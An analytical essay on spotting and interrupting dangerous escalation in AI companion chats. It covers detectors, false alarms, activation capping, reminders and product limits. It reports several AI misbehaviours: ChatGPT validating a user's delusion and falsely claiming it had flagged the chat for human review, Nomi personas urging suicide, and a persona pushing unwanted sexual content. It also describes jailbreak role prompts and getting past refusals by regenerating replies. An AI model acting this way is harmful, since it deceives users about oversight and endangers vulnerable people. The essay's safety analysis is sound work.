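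OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step and hadn't committed to using them on live chats. Zeff notes that it's unclear whether any were running at the time. Adler told Fortune he believes OpenAI could detect the excessive validation but had "disconnected" the signal from its other safety systems (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

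Brooks gave an even clearer signal at the end, when he reported the harm himself and described his state better than any classifier could have. ChatGPT assured him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

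The case is a weaker argument for automatic detection in companion apps than it first appears. It involves a delusion, not a role-play, and Adler's figures have no comparison group of ordinary users. In the tests by Juneja and Lomidze, Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of its replies, so an agreement classifier would probably flag almost every conversation on the app. A high, steady rate of agreement also doesn't show whether a conversation is escalating. To be useful in a companion app, the classifier would need to detect a change, such as a persona that stops disagreeing with the user about the user's friends.

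### Grooming in human chats

Researchers have worked for much longer on the related problem of detecting online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust and gradually moves the conversation toward sex or a meeting. Unlike a companion persona, the adult has a plan, but in both cases a detector has to recognize a dangerous trend across messages that are mostly harmless by themselves.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that moves a window of 50 messages along the chat and classifies each position. It raises an alarm when at least five of the last ten windows are classified as grooming, so one odd passage isn't enough. Its weakness is that developers label every part of a grooming chat as grooming, including the small talk, so the detector learns to treat small talk as a sign of grooming.

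An and colleagues instead use labels for each turn. Exchanging personal information doesn't count as risky, because ordinary people do it too, but introducing sexual topics or trying to arrange a meeting does. They then train the detector to decide when to stop the chat. It earns the largest reward for an early alarm at a risky turn, and loses points for an alarm at a harmless turn or for letting a grooming chat run to the end. These risk labels wouldn't transfer directly to companion apps, where many adults want sexual topics, but labeling the stage of each turn might.

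Published error rates look fairly good but may not hold for live conversations with real children. In a 2012 competition to identify predators in chat logs, the best system reached an F-score of 87.3%, according to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020). If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about one predator in eight, and about one in eight of the people it flagged were innocent. The entrants could use complete conversations, but protecting someone requires detecting the predator before the conversation ends. In many grooming chats used for research, adult volunteers posed as the children. They probably answered differently from real children, which may also have changed what the predators wrote.

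The test data used by An and colleagues, with 11,733 normal chats and only 69 grooming chats, give a better idea of how hard early detection is. A detector that caught all 69 and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal chats would raise 117 false alarms, so only 37% of its alarms would be correct. They also made a smaller test set with ten normal chats for each grooming one, on which the same detector would raise about seven false alarms and 91% of its alarms would be correct.

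Longer chats are also more likely to trigger a false alarm, because each message gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. The normal chats in the test average 36 messages, while the grooming chats average 2,050. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm over 36 messages, and the risk is the same and independent for each message, the chance over 2,050 messages is about 44%. Harmless companion chats can easily run that long, so an error rate measured on short chats would be far too low for them.

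### False alarms and private conversations

How many alarms are correct depends heavily on how common the problem is among the people being monitored. If *b* is the share of users who have the problem, *r* the share of those whom the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Santa Clara University published an article on chatbot psychosis that relays OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 0.07% in a given week. Nobody has published a comparable figure for gradual escalation on companion services, where it could well be higher. For a detector that catches 90% of real cases, the results are:

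| Users with the problem | Correct alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 6% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 48% | 13% |
| 5% | 83% | 44% |

If 0.07% of users are affected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one in 1,600 unaffected users, for at least half of the alarms to be correct. None of the judges tested on AICompanionBench came close to this rate, though they were tested on harder cases. When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 8 million people a week.

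Every false alarm also invades the user's privacy if someone reads the conversation to check it. In the first row of the table, at the 1% rate, about 16 of every 17 people whose chats a reviewer opened would not have the problem, and those chats could be their most intimate conversations. Several of the companion users Deng and colleagues interviewed tried riskier subjects with the characters partly because they valued them as private and non-judgmental. If they thought a stranger might read their chats, some would probably stop confiding in the companion or move to a service with less monitoring.

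Much of the detection can happen without a human reader. A cumulative sum requires storing only one number per conversation, and GAUGE uses probabilities that the model has already calculated. But the stored number is sensitive too, since it amounts to a guess about someone's mental health or sexual interests. If the company is sold, these scores could pass to the buyer along with the company's other data.

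*A Privacy-Preserving Architecture for the Protection of Adolescents in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes software that alerts the child first when it detects possible grooming. A parent can see only the flagged parts of the chat, and only if the child agreed beforehand. A companion app could similarly tell the user before anyone else and show a reviewer as little as possible. However, a teenager who is attached to a persona may not agree to let a parent see anything. A reviewer who sees only turn 110 of the lighthouse story would also miss what the woman said at turn 20.

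## What can interrupt it, and at what cost?

Suppose a detector correctly raises an alarm at turn 110 of the lighthouse story. An intervention could then change how the model computes its next reply, the text it is given beforehand, how Tomas answers, or what the app lets the user do.

### Holding the model near its default

Activation capping works inside the model. A reply's activations place it somewhere between the default assistant and a very different character, and capping sets a floor under that position. In the version that Lu and colleagues tested, each activation *h* changes as follows:

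*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, a vector of length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still write about a lighthouse.

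Capping a single layer did too little, so Lu and colleagues tried several floors and blocks of layers. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each of which told the model to play someone likely to go along with a harmful request, and capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

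A 60% cut would still leave a harmful-answer rate of roughly 26% to 35%, because the jailbreak prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models in the wider study. Without a jailbreak, the same models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the questions. Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the best settings using the same prompts, so the benefit might be smaller with new prompts.

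The evidence on drift consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user tells Qwen that they are afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and gradually withdraws from other people. Without capping, Qwen promises to be with them forever and misses a possible hint of suicide. With capping, it still comforts the user but gently suggests contact with others. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages both times, which makes the replies easy to compare. But the simulated user kept withdrawing whatever Qwen said, so the case study can't show whether better replies would have changed the conversation.

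Capping may still work for a product whose purpose is to play a character, because it may not end the role-play. When Qwen was asked to play the dealer in illegal financial information, the capped model took the part but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A capped Tomas might similarly keep the lighthouse and the soup in the story but decline to lock the door.

The character might also become dull. In Qwen, "dramatic" and "enigmatic" were among the traits furthest from the assistant end of the axis, and in Gemma, "romantic" and "poetic" were among the traits least like the default assistant. Companion companies sell these qualities, and none of the four benchmarks tests whether a character is any good.

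How much capping would change Tomas depends on the floor, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They set it at the 25th percentile of a large collection of answers, most of them from models playing a role, which suggests capping would leave about three-quarters of such answers unchanged. But they also say the floor is roughly the default assistant's average, which should be higher than where most characters fall. In that case, capping would alter most of what Tomas says.

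A company could instead set a separate floor for each persona, based on its position during the harmless opening scenes. Tomas could then move no further from the assistant than he was while making soup. This is untested, and it wouldn't catch a character who turns cruel without moving further from the assistant. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a companion company usually lacks if it rents its model from another developer.

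### Reminders during the conversation

Almost any company can add text to the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) compares ways of doing this in 1,200 simulated conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day over 28 messages (14 from each side). Drift here meant that the model gradually stopped behaving like the student described.

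The researchers added text either on a fixed schedule or only when ratings by four judge models showed that the student had drifted. They also varied the text itself.

| Text added | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| An instruction written for the situation | 87% |

Waiting for signs of drift before intervening worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. If this holds for companions, it is useful because a fixed schedule doesn't need a drift detector.

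The 87% is probably too optimistic, because a separate model wrote each tailored instruction after receiving the judges' scores on 18 items, and the same judges used the same items to measure the result. The researchers also tested these instructions only when drift had triggered them, and they say the parts of the method still need to be tested separately.

The study's aim was to keep a simulated persona in role, so it bears only indirectly on safety. Repeating a character's description might restore a lighthouse keeper's gentleness, but it could also restore a possessive mafia boss's menace. In *Persistent Personas?*, models refused unsafe questions more often as they lost their characters, so reminders of the character might reverse that increase in refusals.

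The way the text was added may be more useful than what it said. The conversation partner never saw it, and the software removed it after one reply. A companion service could use the same method to tell the model that the user may be talking about herself, and that Tomas should unlock the door and ask her whether she is. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI companion.

Some services instead remind the user repeatedly that the chatbot isn't human. Deng and colleagues cite recent work warning that such reminders may create risks of their own. The woman in the lighthouse story presumably knows that Tomas isn't human, and being reminded that no person is there may not help if she has just written that nobody will look for her.

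### Staying in character or stepping out

A persona can refuse without leaving the story. Tomas might laugh, hand back the oars and start talking about breakfast. Alternatively, the app can drop the character and answer as a safety system.

The week-long study by Deng and colleagues describes a few in-character refusals. When a user made an explicit request to Angel Dust, a character from an adult cartoon, he turned it down with a joke, and the user's mood rating fell from 5 to 3. Another user complained about "a group of annoying Indians" in a crowd. The character sympathized about the crowd without joining in the insult, and that user's rating fell from 3 to 2. After other refusals, users' mood ratings didn't change.

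These examples don't show that the refusals caused the drops. The second user was already describing an unpleasant experience, and users gave ratings only about every five minutes. A lower rating may also just reflect disappointment, which matters less than avoiding something harmful. Deng and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with out-of-character ones.

Interviews suggest that interrupting a conversation with a change of tone can make users feel worse. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of companions and general assistants for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One user had talked about their feelings with an OpenAI model and received a reply in a noticeably different tone, marked with a blue badge. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said, comparing it to a punishment. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini,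 which don't change the tone of the conversation.

Parents and experts in developmental psychology similarly suggested "soft stops" rather than abrupt refusals, along with prompts that encourage the user to reflect. They were responding to excerpts from young people's real Character.AI chats, which Yu, Mohi and colleagues showed them for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025). Their suggestions are opinions about what should work, since the study didn't test them on teenagers.

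The best argument for breaking character is that a user can mistake a character's kindness for more of the story. If Tomas tells a woman in danger that he would miss her, she gets affection but no help. The persona that talked to Sewell Setzer was affectionate too. The app could have Tomas calm the scene while it displays a helpline number outside the chat, so that she gets a clear message without losing the character at that moment.

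Either kind of refusal is weak if the user can ask for another reply. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that a refused request often went through on the fifth attempt, and that the service resisted less afterward. If a model has a 70% chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%. This matters most when the user is determined to continue, since someone who has only drifted into the scene may accept the first refusal.

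### What companies have changed

Most measures in use change the product rather than individual replies. Some restrict what users can access or how long they can stay, and others involve another person. There is little independent evidence on these measures.

| Measure | How it could interrupt escalation | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on characters and scenarios | Removes openings that already contain menace | Kieserman and colleagues found gaps in Character.AI's filter for character descriptions, but didn't test its effect on chats |
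| Limits on memory | Keeps an old scene from returning | Tests of memory systems, but apparently none in a companion app |
| Limits on session length | Ends the scene for the day | Apparently none |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Removes the role-play altogether | Apparently none of its effect |
| Alerts to parents | Brings in someone outside the chat | A test of ChatGPT for Teens, partly before its parental controls were fully active |

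Session limits and memory limits depend on each other. A limit of 70 turns would have ended the lighthouse story before Tomas hid the oars, but a saved note that he never wants her to leave could let the next session continue from there. Deleting the note would prevent that, but it would also remove part of what makes a companion appealing.

Character.AI first gave younger users a narrower choice of characters and a more cautious model, then ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The ban is the most complete measure in the table because it prevents the role-play from starting, but it works only if the company knows who is under 18. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues, who works with teenagers, doubted that age checks would stop them, saying they "always do" find a way. Another supported age limits but objected to giving a name and birth date to an outside verification company.

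The minors' accounts still in Character.AI's data don't show whether the ban works, because an account can remain after its owner loses access to the chat. An evaluation would also have to check where the teenagers went. If many moved to a service with fewer safeguards, the ban could have kept them off one app without making them much safer.

Yu and colleagues found that parents and experts disagreed about alerts. Parents tended to see a high risk as soon as a worrying subject appeared, while experts looked for repetition, such as frequent references to self-harm. Parents wanted notices about sex, drugs and bullying, with summaries of risky conversations. Experts preferred to involve others only in a crisis. Looking for repetition suits gradual escalation better, but an alert reserved for a crisis could arrive very late in the escalation.

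Common Sense Media's October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens is a rare outside check on a product with parental controls. OpenAI objected that the controls weren't fully active yet, which makes the alerts hard to judge. The missed crisis referrals are still relevant, because an app that fails to detect a crisis in the chat may also fail to alert a parent. ChatGPT isn't a dedicated companion service, so the result may not apply to one.

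Other outside tests, such as those of Replika and Character.AI personas, assessed the whole product. To evaluate a single measure, a company would have to switch it on for some users and off for others, then let outsiders compare the conversations. Replika's restriction of erotic role-play in early 2023 came closest to such a test, but it had no comparison group.

### Harm from the intervention itself

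Eom and colleagues cite research in which some Replika users responded to the same restriction with grief and distress, because their companion no longer seemed to be the same one. Their own interviewees described similar losses. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one user, a therapist, felt their companion was "being ripped out of my arms". Another spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after Kindroid, a smaller service, updated its model.

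Those changes weren't all safety measures, but a safety measure that alters a persona could feel the same. Activation capping carries an obvious risk of this, because it might make Tomas safer by making him sound like someone else.

Grief over a changed companion doesn't show that the old one was good for the user. A person may miss a persona that kept telling them they needed nobody else, and a company that encouraged the attachment shouldn't be able to use it as a reason never to fix the model. But that doesn't justify changing the model overnight. Eom and colleagues suggest better notice of major changes, a way to appeal disruptive safety interventions, and a way for users to take their data elsewhere. A company could also soften the change by spreading it over several weeks. If it did so secretly, though, it would be steering an intimate relationship without the user's knowledge, and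 the interviewees wanted interventions to be transparent.

Stigma needs a different remedy because it can harm people who were never in danger. One interviewee said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. If the problem is rare, even a good detector could wrongly flag about as many people as it correctly identifies, and both groups would get the same treatment.

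A company can reply that feeling singled out is much less serious than a missed suicide risk. It can also note that Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, where people who left after serious harm, or whom a blunt warning helped, are less likely to be found. Both points are fair, and they justify interrupting on uncertain evidence, but only with something mild enough that it won't much bother a wrongly flagged user. A small banner with a helpline is mild enough, unlike locking the account or replacing the companion.

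### Dark fiction for adults

Many adults want the content that these measures restrict. In the Reddit posts Kieserman and colleagues read, one user rehearsed situations that had once set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt in the role-play. Others wrote fan fiction, or enjoyed being loved and cared for in ways they had never experienced. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much, and one user said the filter now blocked even cuddling and kissing. Kieserman and colleagues warn that strict limits might push such users to less regulated services.

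The argument from adult autonomy is strong. An adult can buy a novel in which a man locks a woman in a lighthouse, and it's hard to see why the same adult shouldn't help write one.

Choosing a dark story doesn't mean accepting everything the persona adds to it. Eom and colleagues interviewed a user who had a Nomi companion called Lauren, primarily to work through their emotions rather than for sex. Lauren began bringing up a sexual fetish. The user tried everything that other users recommended to stop it, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. A companion can also use a person's remark about dreading home as material for the next scene, which a novel can't do.

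Respect for users' autonomy supports some restrictions, as long as users set them. A user could choose how far a story may go, and the companion would have to stop when she told it to. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters intended for intimacy, or adding tags and trigger warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. They note that this is harder for chat, because nobody can review the text before the model writes it. Users can learn from a tag that a character is a mafia boss, but not how his story will have developed by turn 150.

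Many adults who dislike filters still accept a limit around self-harm. One interviewee wanted the service to intervene over suicide or pedophilia but opposed guardrails that "neuter the personality" of the AI. This limit is sensible, though it would occasionally interrupt a novelist whose story ends in suicide.

### Nomi's objection to censorship

Nomi's developer has been among the companies most opposed to moderation. After the Nomi chatbot Erin told Al Nowatzki to kill himself, Nowatzki suggested that the app show a suicide hotline notice when a chat became troubling. Harrison Dupré reports that the company declined and called such moderation "censorship" of its AI's language and thoughts. ISPR's *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide*, a commentary on the case, connects this stance to the company's marketing, which promised a companion "with memory and a soul".

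The company also made a better argument, that simple word blocks and blind refusals to discuss sensitive subjects "have severe consequences of their own". It said it preferred to teach the AI to listen and care. A person who finally mentions suicide and gets an automatic refusal may well feel shut out. The users who described safety systems as a punishment give this some support.

But it's an argument against blocking words, and Nowatzki had asked for a notice, which blocks nothing. According to 404 Media, Replika sends a link to a suicide prevention hotline if a user seems suicidal, so the idea is clearly compatible with running a companion app. (The link doesn't fix the replies around it, as Replika's poor results with simulated users who had a suicide plan show.)

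Nomi's developer trains its companions to care, and that training shapes what they say. The developer therefore can't easily claim that a safety notice would interfere with a companion's own thoughts. The training also didn't stop Crystal, the second companion Nowatzki tried, from recommending suicide methods.

The user's freedom is at stake. Lauren's user wanted the sexual talk to stop but couldn't stop it. Another person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said they left Nomi because its developers became confrontational with anyone who raised legitimate problems on the company's Discord.
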